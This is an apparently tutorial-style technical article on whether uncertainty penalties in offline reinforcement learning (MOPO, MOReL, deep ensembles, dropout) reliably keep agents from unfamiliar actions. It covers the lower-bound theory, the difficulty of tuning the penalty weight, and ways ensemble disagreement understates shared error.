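# How reliable uncertainty estimates are when they are used to penalize an agent's unfamiliar actions

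## How uncertainty penalties are meant to stop unfamiliar actions

In reinforcement learning, an uncertainty penalty is an amount that a system subtracts from the reward or value it predicts for an action, and it is larger when the prediction is less certain. Researchers use such penalties mostly for agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't test their predictions before acting on them. Predictions for actions outside the record should be uncertain, so the penalty should make those actions look bad and keep the agent to actions whose consequences the record shows. The method depends on the uncertainty estimate, which, like the predictions, usually comes from neural networks.

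### Learning from a fixed dataset

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state $s$ (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action $a$, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a next state $s'$. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A good policy collects a large total reward over time, with later rewards usually multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 for each step of delay. Most of this subject concerns state-action pairs, because whether an action is familiar depends on the state in which it is taken. For example, braking hard may be routine at a red light but unheard of on an empty motorway.

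Agents ordinarily learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, they get only a dataset of past steps that another policy collected, and have to find a better policy without interacting with the environment. This can be safer and cheaper than trial and error. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of driving, where an agent that learns on the road may crash and hurt people, while one that learns from recordings of a safe driver avoids much of that risk.

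Many of these agents rely on a learned value function, or Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that follows a state-action pair. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The dataset seldom contains the full results of following the policy being learned, so the training target is the recorded reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next step, $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the current policy would take in $s'$. Training a value estimate on another value estimate is called bootstrapping. The state $s'$ comes from the dataset, but the action $a'$ may not.

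The network produces a number for $(s', a')$ anyway. It applies the same arithmetic to any input and has no output reserved for "no data here". Training constrains its outputs near the data, but elsewhere they are whatever the fitted weights happen to give. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error and pointed out that the estimate for a pair can be arbitrarily bad without enough data near it.

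Errors in the value estimates matter more because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 5, and each estimate has its own error, equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 6.6. The agent takes that action, and bootstrapping copies its estimate into the value of the previous state, so the overestimate spreads back to the values of earlier states.

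An agent that can act freely corrects an overrated action by trying it, getting a disappointing reward and lowering its estimate, but an agent learning from a fixed dataset can't do this. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper. They trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and identical data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. When they instead trained an agent on recordings of an expert, it soon drifted to actions the expert never took, because it had extrapolated high values for them, and it failed to learn the task.

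The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that if a policy can produce actions that the Q-function overvalues, it will learn to produce them. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) says that the usual stabilizing methods from trial-and-error learning, such as keeping two value estimates to limit the effect of taking the maximum, reduce this overestimation only slightly. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that value estimates for actions unlike those in the dataset are less certain and more likely to have large errors, which then accumulate. If so, a measure of uncertainty could identify which estimates to distrust.

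### Learning a model of the environment

An agent can also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Feeding the model's predictions back into it produces a rollout, a sequence of simulated steps that the agent can practise on as if they were real experience. Rollouts are useful because they let the agent predict the consequences of behaviour that nobody recorded, but they are also risky because the model may be wrong about that behaviour.

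The model fits the dataset and may be wrong anywhere else. If it overestimates the reward in some part of the environment, a policy trained to maximize predicted reward will tend to end up there, a problem called model exploitation. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed this in *MOReL* when they trained policies in a learned model with no safeguard. The policies at first performed about as well as those from existing offline methods, but after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, their performance in the actual simulator declined on three of the four robots tested.

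### What the penalty measures

Epistemic uncertainty about an outcome comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data could reduce it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself and remains however much data there is. Someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times has almost no epistemic uncertainty about the coin but still can't predict the next toss. A penalty on unfamiliar actions should respond to epistemic uncertainty, since a familiar action can also have noisy results.

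The most common way to estimate this uncertainty is with a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The estimate is the spread of their predictions for one input. The reasoning is that training makes the networks agree where there is data and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compute the spread as the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions. Each of their networks predicts both an average outcome and how much outcomes vary around it, and comparing only the averages is a way to keep the randomness of the outcome out of the estimate. Monte Carlo dropout instead gets a spread from a single network by running it many times with different random units switched off.

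### The graded penalty and the cut-off

Write $u(s,a)$ for the uncertainty estimate. The penalized reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between reward and uncertainty. With $\lambda = 2$, an action with uncertainty 0.5 has to promise one extra point of reward to compete with an action that carries no uncertainty at all. The agent then learns its values from the penalized reward:

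$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The penalty also lowers the value of familiar actions that lead towards unfamiliar states, because bootstrapping passes the deduction back to earlier actions, just as it does with overestimates.

MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, applies this graded form to steps simulated by a dynamics model. They prove that the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, provided that $u$ is nowhere smaller than the model's error. They acknowledged that they had no such $u$. In practice, they used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted for the next step. This is an estimate of how noisy the outcome is rather than a measure of disagreement between the networks, so Ni and colleagues class it as aleatoric. Two networks could predict quite different next states, each with little noise,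 and the penalty would stay small.

The penalty still improved results in some of the 2020 experiments. In one of them, the data came from a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The algorithm that MOPO builds on, which has no penalty, averaged a return of about 14. MOPO averaged about 2,531, somewhat above the best single episode in the data. But on one standard Hopper dataset, the version without the penalty scored 56 and MOPO scored 24, though scores varied widely between runs.

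Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Yu and colleagues advise a larger value where $u$ understates the true error and a smaller one where $u$ overstates it, but nobody can determine the true error from the dataset. According to Ni and colleagues, researchers commonly tune a method's settings on offline benchmarks by measuring how well the final policy performs in the real environment. This is fine for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't help someone who chose offline learning because trying out bad policies is dangerous.

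MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, uses a cut-off instead of a sliding scale. A detector labels every state-action pair known or unknown. In the idealized version, a pair is known only if the model's prediction is guaranteed to lie within a set distance of the truth, so a pair can be unknown even where the model is accurate. In the practical version, a pair is unknown if the largest gap between any two predictions from an ensemble of four dynamics models exceeds a threshold that the user tunes. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an artificial state called HALT. It cannot leave HALT, and every step there incurs a large penalty $\kappa$. This pessimistic model is meant to give a cautious estimate of a policy's return, and in their experiments the estimate never substantially exceeded the policy's return in the simulator.

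*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats MOReL and MOPO as similar methods that differ mainly in whether they sort pairs or subtract from rewards. Yu and colleagues favour the graded penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. The same feature weakens the penalty as a safeguard, since a high enough predicted reward can outweigh it. A cut-off with a very large $\kappa$ avoids this problem, but it deducts nothing for a pair just under the threshold.

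The cut-off remains in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined episodes in flagged regions in much the same way, but the agent then receives zero reward instead of a large negative one. Zero reward deters an agent only if it would expect positive reward from continuing. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, the agent would have reason to enter flagged regions to end the episode early.

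### A bandit with one unseen arm

Ni and colleagues give a small example using a bandit, which is a row of slot-machine arms with a reward after each pull and no changing states. Theirs has two arms. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The dataset holds ten runs of 100 pulls each, and all 1,000 pulls are of arm 0, so it contains no information about arm 1.

An ensemble of small networks is trained to predict each arm's reward. The spread of their predictions is about ten times as large on arm 1 as on arm 0. This happens because each arm has its own input to the network, and the weights attached to arm 1's input get no training signal. Those weights stay near their random starting values, which differ from network to network.

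Now add the penalty. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the ensemble's average predictions for the two arms, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ the spreads. The agent prefers arm 0 whenever $m_0 - \lambda u_0 > m_1 - \lambda u_1$, which, since $u_1$ is larger than $u_0$, is the same as

$$\lambda > \frac{m_1 - m_0}{u_1 - u_0}$$

In a hypothetical example, the networks' predictions have a spread of 0.03 for arm 0, which is in the data, and 0.3 for arm 1, which is not. The average prediction for arm 0 is 0.5. If the average prediction for arm 1 is 0.7, any $\lambda$ above about 0.74 keeps the agent on arm 0. Even if the average prediction for arm 1 is 1, the maximum reward, a $\lambda$ of 2 is enough. With these penalties, the agent always chooses arm 0, regardless of arm 1's true reward.

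The method works in this case, but it can also make the agent miss out on reward. Ni and colleagues tested their agents on bandits where arm 1 gave a reward with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. At 0.99, an agent that never leaves arm 0 misses nearly half the available reward. They use the example to argue against heavy penalties. Their own agent trains without a penalty and remembers what has happened so far in the run, so it can try arm 1 briefly and then settle on whichever arm is better. It gains much more when arm 1 is good than it loses when arm 1 is bad.

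On larger tasks, how much a penalty lowers the score depends on its weight. One method, tested on twelve simulated walking and running datasets, averaged 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a light one and 57.4 with the heaviest. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On one Hopper dataset, however, adding a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8.

For the bandit, this is a convincing argument about average reward, but it assumes that a trial pull does little harm. If one pull of arm 1 could do irreparable damage, an agent that never leaves arm 0 is better.

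But the protection came entirely from the gap between the two spreads, and $\lambda$ can only magnify an existing gap. Suppose the networks had all predicted about 0.9 for arm 1, with the same spread of 0.03 as for arm 0, but arm 1 actually paid out once in a hundred pulls. The two penalties would cancel, so the agent would pull arm 1 at every setting of $\lambda$. Yu and colleagues conceded in 2020 that without reliable uncertainty estimates outside the data, a policy might behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. The bandit example makes this concern more specific, because the penalty fails there when the spread is small and the prediction is wrong.

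## What an uncertainty estimate must satisfy for the penalty to work

Yu and colleagues proved that MOPO's penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, and their proof shows how large the penalty has to be and for which state-action pairs.

### A lower bound on the true return

The true return $\eta(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted reward it would collect on average in the real environment, and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ is its return in the learned dynamics model. We assume that the agent knows the reward function, so the model can only be wrong about next states.

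Now imagine running the policy in the model for $j$ steps and then moving it to the real environment, starting from whatever state the model has reached. Call the average return of this hybrid run $W_j$. With $j=0$ the policy never enters the model, so $W_0 = \eta(\pi)$. As $j$ grows, $W_j$ approaches $\hat\eta(\pi)$. The gap between the two returns is therefore a sum of small differences:

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (W_{j+1} - W_j)$$

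The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition. After the pair $(s_j,a_j)$, one run draws the next state from the environment and the other draws it from the model, and both then continue in the real environment. What separates them is how much better the model's next state is than the real one. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the true return from state $s$ onwards, and let $T$ and $\hat T$ be the next-state distributions of the environment and the model. Then the one-step error is

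$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]$$

and $W_{j+1}-W_j$ is the average of $\gamma^{j+1}G(s_j,a_j)$ over the model's rollouts. For example, suppose the model predicts that a robot will land upright, a state truly worth 50, when in fact it will fall and collect nothing more. Then $G=50$. If this happens on the first step, with $\gamma=0.99$ and no other errors, the model overrates the policy by 49.5. The same mistake 100 steps later adds only about 18.

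Suppose now that $\lambda u(s,a) \ge \gamma|G(s,a)|$ for every pair. The penalties along a rollout then add up to at least the gap, so

$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the penalized return. The agent can estimate it without knowing where the policy would go in the real environment, because the average runs over rollouts in the model. But $u$ therefore has to cover the errors at the pairs the policy reaches in the model, including pairs whose states result from earlier model errors.

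The agent can't compute $G$, because it depends on the unknown true values. Yu and colleagues replace it with a constant $c$ times a distance between $\hat T$ and $T$. They require $u$ to be at least that distance for all states and actions, and set $\lambda = \gamma c$. One distance they consider is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then values lie between 0 and 100, and $c=100$ is enough. (If rewards can be as low as $-1$, the range doubles and $c$ has to double too, a factor that the paper leaves out.)

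This version of the bound is very loose. Even if the total variation distance is only 0.01 at every step, the penalties along a rollout add up to 99, when the highest possible return is 100. The bound is even looser on the simulated robots used as benchmarks, where the real next state is a single point but the model predicts a bell curve. The total variation distance between the two is always 1, its maximum, however close the prediction is.

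The other main option is Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. When both distributions are single points, it is the distance between them. The constant $c$ then limits how fast the true value can change between nearby states. For a robot near the edge of a cliff, a position error of a few centimetres could matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that one generally cannot verify the limit set by $c$ from offline data.

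With a valid $u$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes the penalized return satisfies, for every other policy $\pi$,

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along $\pi$'s rollouts in the model. The factor 2 arises because the penalty lowers the score of $\pi$ once, and the model may have underrated $\pi$ by as much again. Since $u$ should be small for the policy that collected the data, the agent should do at least about as well as that policy.

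### The ξ-uncertainty quantifier

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, put a parallel condition on value estimates. Their tasks last $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it already has a value estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ for the following step, and it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the average of $\hat V_{h+1}$ over next states. Call that estimate $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1}$, and call the exact figure, which only someone who knew the environment could compute, $\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1}$. The algorithm subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$ from its estimate. This penalty is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if

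$$\Pr\Big(\big|\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)-\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)\ \text{for all } s,a,h\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\xi$$

The probability is over the datasets that the collection process might have produced. With $\xi=0.05$, at least 95% of possible datasets give a penalty that covers the error at every state, action and step.

Covering each error 95% of the time is a much weaker condition than covering all of them at once 95% of the time. Take a bandit with 100 arms, one recorded pull of each, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of 1.96 covers any given arm's error in 95% of datasets, but it covers all 100 errors at once in fewer than 1% of them. Covering all 100 in 95% of datasets takes a penalty of about 3.5.

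Because the condition holds at every pair, it covers every policy, including the one the agent ends up with. That policy is hard to cover because the agent chose it using the same data that produced the errors. A bound that held only for the policy that collected the data would give no assurance where the new policy's actions differ.

Jin and colleagues show that, when the condition holds, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. Large penalties elsewhere don't weaken this guarantee. To be useful, a bound must also be small somewhere. Setting $\Gamma_h=H$ everywhere is valid, because no error can exceed $H$, the highest possible total reward, but it gives the agent no basis for choosing between actions.

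Researchers can prove that a penalty meets the condition in some settings. If there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, the penalty can depend on how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a simple penalty of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task and $n$ is the number of visits to the pair. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty in a 100-step task is 1 for a pair with 10,000 visits and 20 for a pair with 25. The paper describes this penalty as overly pessimistic and gives a smaller one that uses the estimated variance of what follows the action. Jin and colleagues prove the condition for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in features known in advance. Neither result covers a neural network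 that learns its own features.

The theoretical analysis in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* sets the penalty to its highest possible value outside a trusted region, so the penalty is automatically valid there. Inside the region, the penalty is a scaled uncertainty estimate, which is valid only if it covers the errors there. The method therefore still depends on the estimate for every pair it treats as familiar.

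### Four different ways to be right

An uncertainty estimate can be useful without being a valid bound on the error, and papers often test for a weaker property. For example, suppose an agent has four actions, A to D, whose predicted values are wrong by 1, 2, 3 and 94. Each estimate below has one good property and lacks the others.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 94 |
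| Valid bound | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Calibrated on average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Correct ranking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Detection of errors above 50, alarm at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A valid bound guarantees that no penalized value exceeds the true value. The bound in the table does this, but its average is four times the average error, so it isn't calibrated. It is also the same for all four actions, so subtracting it doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

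Calibration guarantees that uncertainty estimates match the errors on average over some set of inputs. An estimate of 25 for every action matches the average error in the table, but it doesn't rank the actions and it understates the error on D by 69. The set of inputs also matters, because researchers usually check calibration on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and a new policy may encounter different inputs. Conformal calibration, which sizes intervals using errors on held-out data, also gives a guarantee on average.

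A correctly ranked estimate is larger when the error is larger, so it tells an agent which of two predictions to trust more, but not by how much. In the table, the ranked estimate never reaches the alarm level of 0.5, so it fails to flag D. An alarm level of 0.35 would work, but only someone who knew the errors could choose it. Rank correlation, a common way to score the ordering, can also be high when an estimate ranks a large error far too low. If an estimate orders 999 out of 1,000 pairs perfectly but puts the pair with the largest error in the middle, its rank correlation with the error is still above 0.998.

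Detection above a threshold guarantees that the detector flags every pair whose error is larger than a chosen size. A cut-off method like MOReL needs this, because it forbids flagged pairs whatever reward the model predicts for them. The detector in the table doesn't distinguish between A, B and C, and its output of 1 for D is far below the error of 94. It would have almost no effect as a graded penalty with a small $\lambda$. Errors just below the threshold can still add up over a long rollout.

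### Why the data cannot reveal the right weight

The difference between ranking and bounding appears when an agent has to choose a weight $\lambda$. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted and true value of 10 and a spread of 0.5. An unfamiliar action has a predicted value of 30, a true value of −100 and a spread of 5. The spreads rank the actions correctly, since the unfamiliar action has both the larger spread and the larger error.

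| $\lambda$ | Familiar action's score | Unfamiliar action's score | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 | the unfamiliar action |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | the familiar action |
| 26 | −3 | −100 | the familiar action |

The agent switches to the familiar action at $\lambda\approx4.44$. Between that value and 26, it makes the right choice even though the penalty is too small to bound the error. At $\lambda=5$, the unfamiliar action scores 5, which is 105 more than it is worth, and the agent avoids it only because the familiar action scores higher. If the familiar action had been worth 7, it would have scored 4.5, and the agent would have taken the disastrous action. At $\lambda=26$, the penalty on the unfamiliar action equals its error of 130, so the agent would take it only if every alternative scored below −100.

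For a bound to hold everywhere, $\lambda$ must be at least the highest ratio of error to spread at any pair. Adding an action with an error of 130 and a spread of 0.5 would raise the required $\lambda$ to 260, and the familiar action would then also lose 130 points.

An offline dataset isn't enough to determine this highest ratio. A second environment could be identical to the first except that the unfamiliar action really is worth 30. Neither dataset contains the action, so the data, networks and spreads are the same in both environments. Any rule that chooses $\lambda$ from the data must therefore choose the same value in both. If $\lambda$ is below 4.44, the agent loses 110 in the first environment, and if it is above 4.44, the agent loses 20 in the second. Holding out some of the data doesn't help, because the error on the familiar action is 0 and every $\lambda$ passes the test. An assumption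 such as linearity can link unfamiliar actions to familiar ones, but the data can't confirm that the assumption holds where there are no data.

Researchers who want to stay offline must estimate each candidate policy's return from the dataset, which is called off-policy evaluation. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) shows that choosing between policies is no easier than off-policy evaluation in the worst case. The evaluation method also has settings to tune, which *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as a chicken-and-egg situation. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that policies are easier to evaluate and rank when the algorithm keeps them close to the policy that collected the data, but those policies need a penalty least.

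*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses a closely related setting, which controls how far a new policy may stray from the recorded actions. It argues that nobody can realistically tune this setting offline, because that would require knowing when to stop trusting the evaluation method. It proposes letting the user adjust the setting while the agent is running.

The return in the model is no substitute, since it can favor the wrong $\lambda$. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal D with different values of $\lambda$. At 0.5 and below, the policies earned high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors. Evaluating the policies on the real dynamics showed that 1.0 worked well. Someone who saw only the rewards in the model might well have picked a lower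 value.

*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes accounting for such tests by giving each method a fixed number of episodes in the real environment to choose among its trained policies. This makes comparisons fairer, and it suits applications where a bad episode is expensive rather than dangerous.

### Whether practical penalties approximate the theoretical one

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the theory requires a distance between the learned and the true dynamics. Nobody can compute this without access to the true dynamics, so practical methods substitute a heuristic. Lu and colleagues compare six of these heuristics, including the largest predicted noise (MOPO), the largest gap between two networks' predictions (MOReL) and the standard deviation of the whole ensemble.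 They also found that the published code for MOReL has no HALT state, although the MOReL paper's theory relies on one.

The usual justification for the heuristics is that they correlate with error. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives this as the motivation for explicit penalties, and warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often hurt performance. Lu and colleagues measured such correlations with statistics that don't depend on the penalty's scale, because methods multiply the penalty by $\lambda$. These correlations are sensible for comparing heuristics, but they can't show that an estimate bounds the error, because dividing every estimate by 100 would leave them unchanged.

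Indirect evidence also suggests that the heuristics aren't a consistent proxy for the theoretical distance. In the theory, $\lambda=\gamma c$ depends on the environment and the chosen distance, not on the dataset. But when Lu and colleagues searched for the settings with the best real performance, the best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08 across datasets and types of penalty. For the simulated robot Hopper, with the same type of penalty, it was 4.46 on one dataset and 37.28 on another. They tuned the rollout length and the number of networks at the same time, so these weights aren't direct measurements of how far the penalty understates the error, but an eightfold difference would be surprising if the heuristic were a fixed multiple of the true distance.

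Lu and colleagues also tried a rule that adjusts $\lambda$ automatically until the average penalty reaches a set level. With the same settings for all datasets, it raised the average benchmark score from 34.2 for MOPO to 49.0, although they also changed the type of penalty and the rollout length. The rule accounts for different heuristics having different units, but it uses only the uncertainty estimates and never compares them with errors.

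Yu and colleagues tested their heuristic more directly by replacing it with the model's true prediction error, which the simulator provided in two of their four tasks. On a dataset from a simulated two-legged runner, the true error gave a return of 6,984, compared with 6,406 for MOPO's heuristic and 6,409 for no penalty. When the same robot had to learn to jump, the true error gave 3,819 and the heuristic 4,017, while runs without a penalty averaged −981 and varied enormously. They took the small gaps between the heuristic and the true error as a sign that the heuristic estimates uncertainty well. The jumping task shows that some penalty was important, but a heuristic that matches or beats the true error on return need not resemble it, and on the running data removing the heuristic made almost no difference to the average.

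Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a stronger reason not to infer from good benchmark scores that the penalties are accurate. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left everything else the same, the existing methods failed completely on most of the tasks. A perfect model has no errors, so the correct penalty is zero, and the theory predicts that the agent should do at least as well as before.

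The cause was that the rollouts were cut short. The proof assumes that they run to the end of the task, but researchers stop them after a few steps to limit the build-up of errors. MOPO used one or five steps on the standard benchmarks. Some states are then reachable only on the last step. The agent uses its value estimates for those states as training targets but never corrects them, because no rollout continues from there. Bootstrapping spreads the resulting overestimates to other states. Sims and colleagues calculated that errors in the learned model could explain the exploding values they saw only if rewards in the rollouts were around $10^8$, but the actual rewards stayed below 10. They conclude that existing penalties help mainly by lowering the values of these edge-of-reach states. If so, a penalty could improve benchmark scores even if it were far from the model's true error.

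## What ensembles and dropout measure, and why they can be confident and wrong

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both measure how much a prediction changes when something random about the network changes, such as its starting weights. If the predictions scatter around the true value, the spread is a good guide to the error. But they can also cluster around a wrong value.

### How an ensemble produces an uncertainty estimate

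Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the standard recipe for deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. By default, it uses five networks with the same architecture, each trained on the whole dataset with the examples in a different random order. Bagging instead trains each network on its own random resample of the data, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. In their experiments, bagging made the results worse.

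For an input $x$, network $m$ outputs a predicted average $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. Training makes the following loss small on the recorded outcomes $y$:

$$\frac{\log\sigma_m^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)}$$

A network can make its misses cheaper by predicting more noise, but the logarithm charges it for doing so. With $M$ networks and an average prediction of $\bar\mu$, the ensemble's total variance is

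$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The average of the predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and its square root is the disagreement.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended using the total uncertainty, which combines the networks' disagreement with the noise they predict, whereas many penalties use only the disagreement. Disagreement alone was already a common heuristic. They tested it on a toy problem with 20 noisy points from the curve $y=x^3$ and found it inferior to training the networks to predict the noise as well.

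### The error that all the networks share

Let $f$ be the true average outcome at some input. The members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-f)^2=(\bar\mu-f)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The last term is the squared disagreement. The term before it is this ensemble's squared bias, which nobody can compute without knowing $f$.

Suppose five networks predict rewards of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 for an action whose true reward is 3. Their disagreement, measured by the standard deviation, is 0.14, while the error of their average is 7. Disagreement accounts for 0.02 of their average squared error of 49.02. The weight $\lambda$ would have to be about 50 for the penalty to cover the error. Training another 500 networks wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same small spread.

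Networks in an ensemble can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They have the same architecture, and the same regularization (pressure towards simple functions during training) can make them all smooth over the same sharp drop. They have even more in common when they share layers to save compute, as in some reinforcement learning ensembles, or when they are reward models that start from one pretrained network. If the hidden layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the members may disagree no more about the unfamiliar input than about the familiar one.

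The members are also trained on the same data. For example, a slot-machine arm might pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, yet pay 1 on all three recorded pulls. This happens in one dataset out of eight. Every network that fits those pulls will predict about 1, and no member of the ensemble is trained on any of the other seven possible datasets.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use this distinction to list what ensembles omit. If one could redraw the dataset and retrain many times, predictions would vary because of both the data drawn and the randomness of training. An ensemble varies only the training, so disagreement among its members omits the variation between datasets. It also omits the bias that would remain after averaging over all datasets and training runs.

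Disagreement between ensemble members does not measure the error they share, and this matters more when an agent acts on their average. If five members scatter independently around a common centre, their average has a fifth of the variance of a single member. Averaging therefore removes most of the error that disagreement measures, and what remains is mostly the error that the members share.

### Very wide networks ignore the labels when they disagree

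Theory gives an exact formula for disagreement in one idealized case. Neural tangent kernel theory, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, describes networks whose layers are infinitely wide. Under suitable starting weights and learning rates, a network trained until it fits labels $y_i$ at inputs $x_i$ predicts

$$f_m(x)=\sum_i k_i(x)\,y_i+\Big[f_m^{0}(x)-\sum_i k_i(x)\,f_m^{0}(x_i)\Big]$$

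Here $f_m^0$ is the network's output before training. The coefficients $k_i(x)$ determine how much each training example counts at $x$. They depend on the architecture and the inputs, and are the same for every member.

The labels appear only in the first sum, which is the same for every member, so all disagreement comes from the bracket. The bracket is the difference between the untrained network's output at $x$ and the value interpolated from its outputs at the training inputs. This difference is zero at a training input and tends to grow as $x$ becomes less like the training inputs.

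For example, suppose $x$ lies halfway between two recorded inputs, so that each coefficient is 0.5, and the brackets of three networks are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. If both recorded rewards are 10, the networks predict 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2. If the recorded rewards are −1,000 and 1,020, the networks make the same predictions with the same spread, although a prediction of 10 now deserves much less trust.

In this idealized case, one could therefore calculate the disagreement everywhere before recording any rewards. It measures coverage, meaning how well the training inputs surround $x$ by the network's own standard of similarity. This is useful for spotting unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't show whether rewards change gently or wildly between the recorded points. The disagreement also isn't in the same units as the rewards. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars makes every error 100 times as large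 but doesn't change the disagreement, so $\lambda$ would have to be 100 times as large too. Rescaling the labels before training fixes the units, but the disagreement still doesn't respond to how erratic the rewards are.

The formula is a limiting case. Real networks have finite width, and their coefficients change during training in ways that depend on the labels, so a real ensemble may respond to the labels to some extent.

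### Far from the data

Most of the networks in this field use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Along any straight line away from the data, the input eventually enters the last piece, and from there the output changes at a constant rate.

Each member of an ensemble eventually extrapolates along its own straight line. If the slopes differ, disagreement grows in proportion to distance from the data, but the error can grow faster. Suppose the truth is $x^3$, the data stop at $x=4$, and the networks extrapolate from there in straight lines whose slopes average 48 with a standard deviation of 5. At $x=10$ the average prediction is 352, the truth is 1,000 and the disagreement is 30, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ would need to be about 22 to cover the error. At $x=20$ it would need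 to be about 90, and it keeps growing with $x$, so no fixed weight is large enough everywhere.

Networks that output probabilities have the opposite problem, because their disagreement can vanish far from the training data. Suppose an ensemble in a dynamics model predicts whether the robot stays upright. Each network computes a score and converts it into a probability. If the score for "upright" rises by between 1.8 and 2.2 per unit of distance from the data, depending on the network, then every network gives a probability above 99.999% at 10 units. The probabilities are almost identical, even though the scores differ more than they did near the data.

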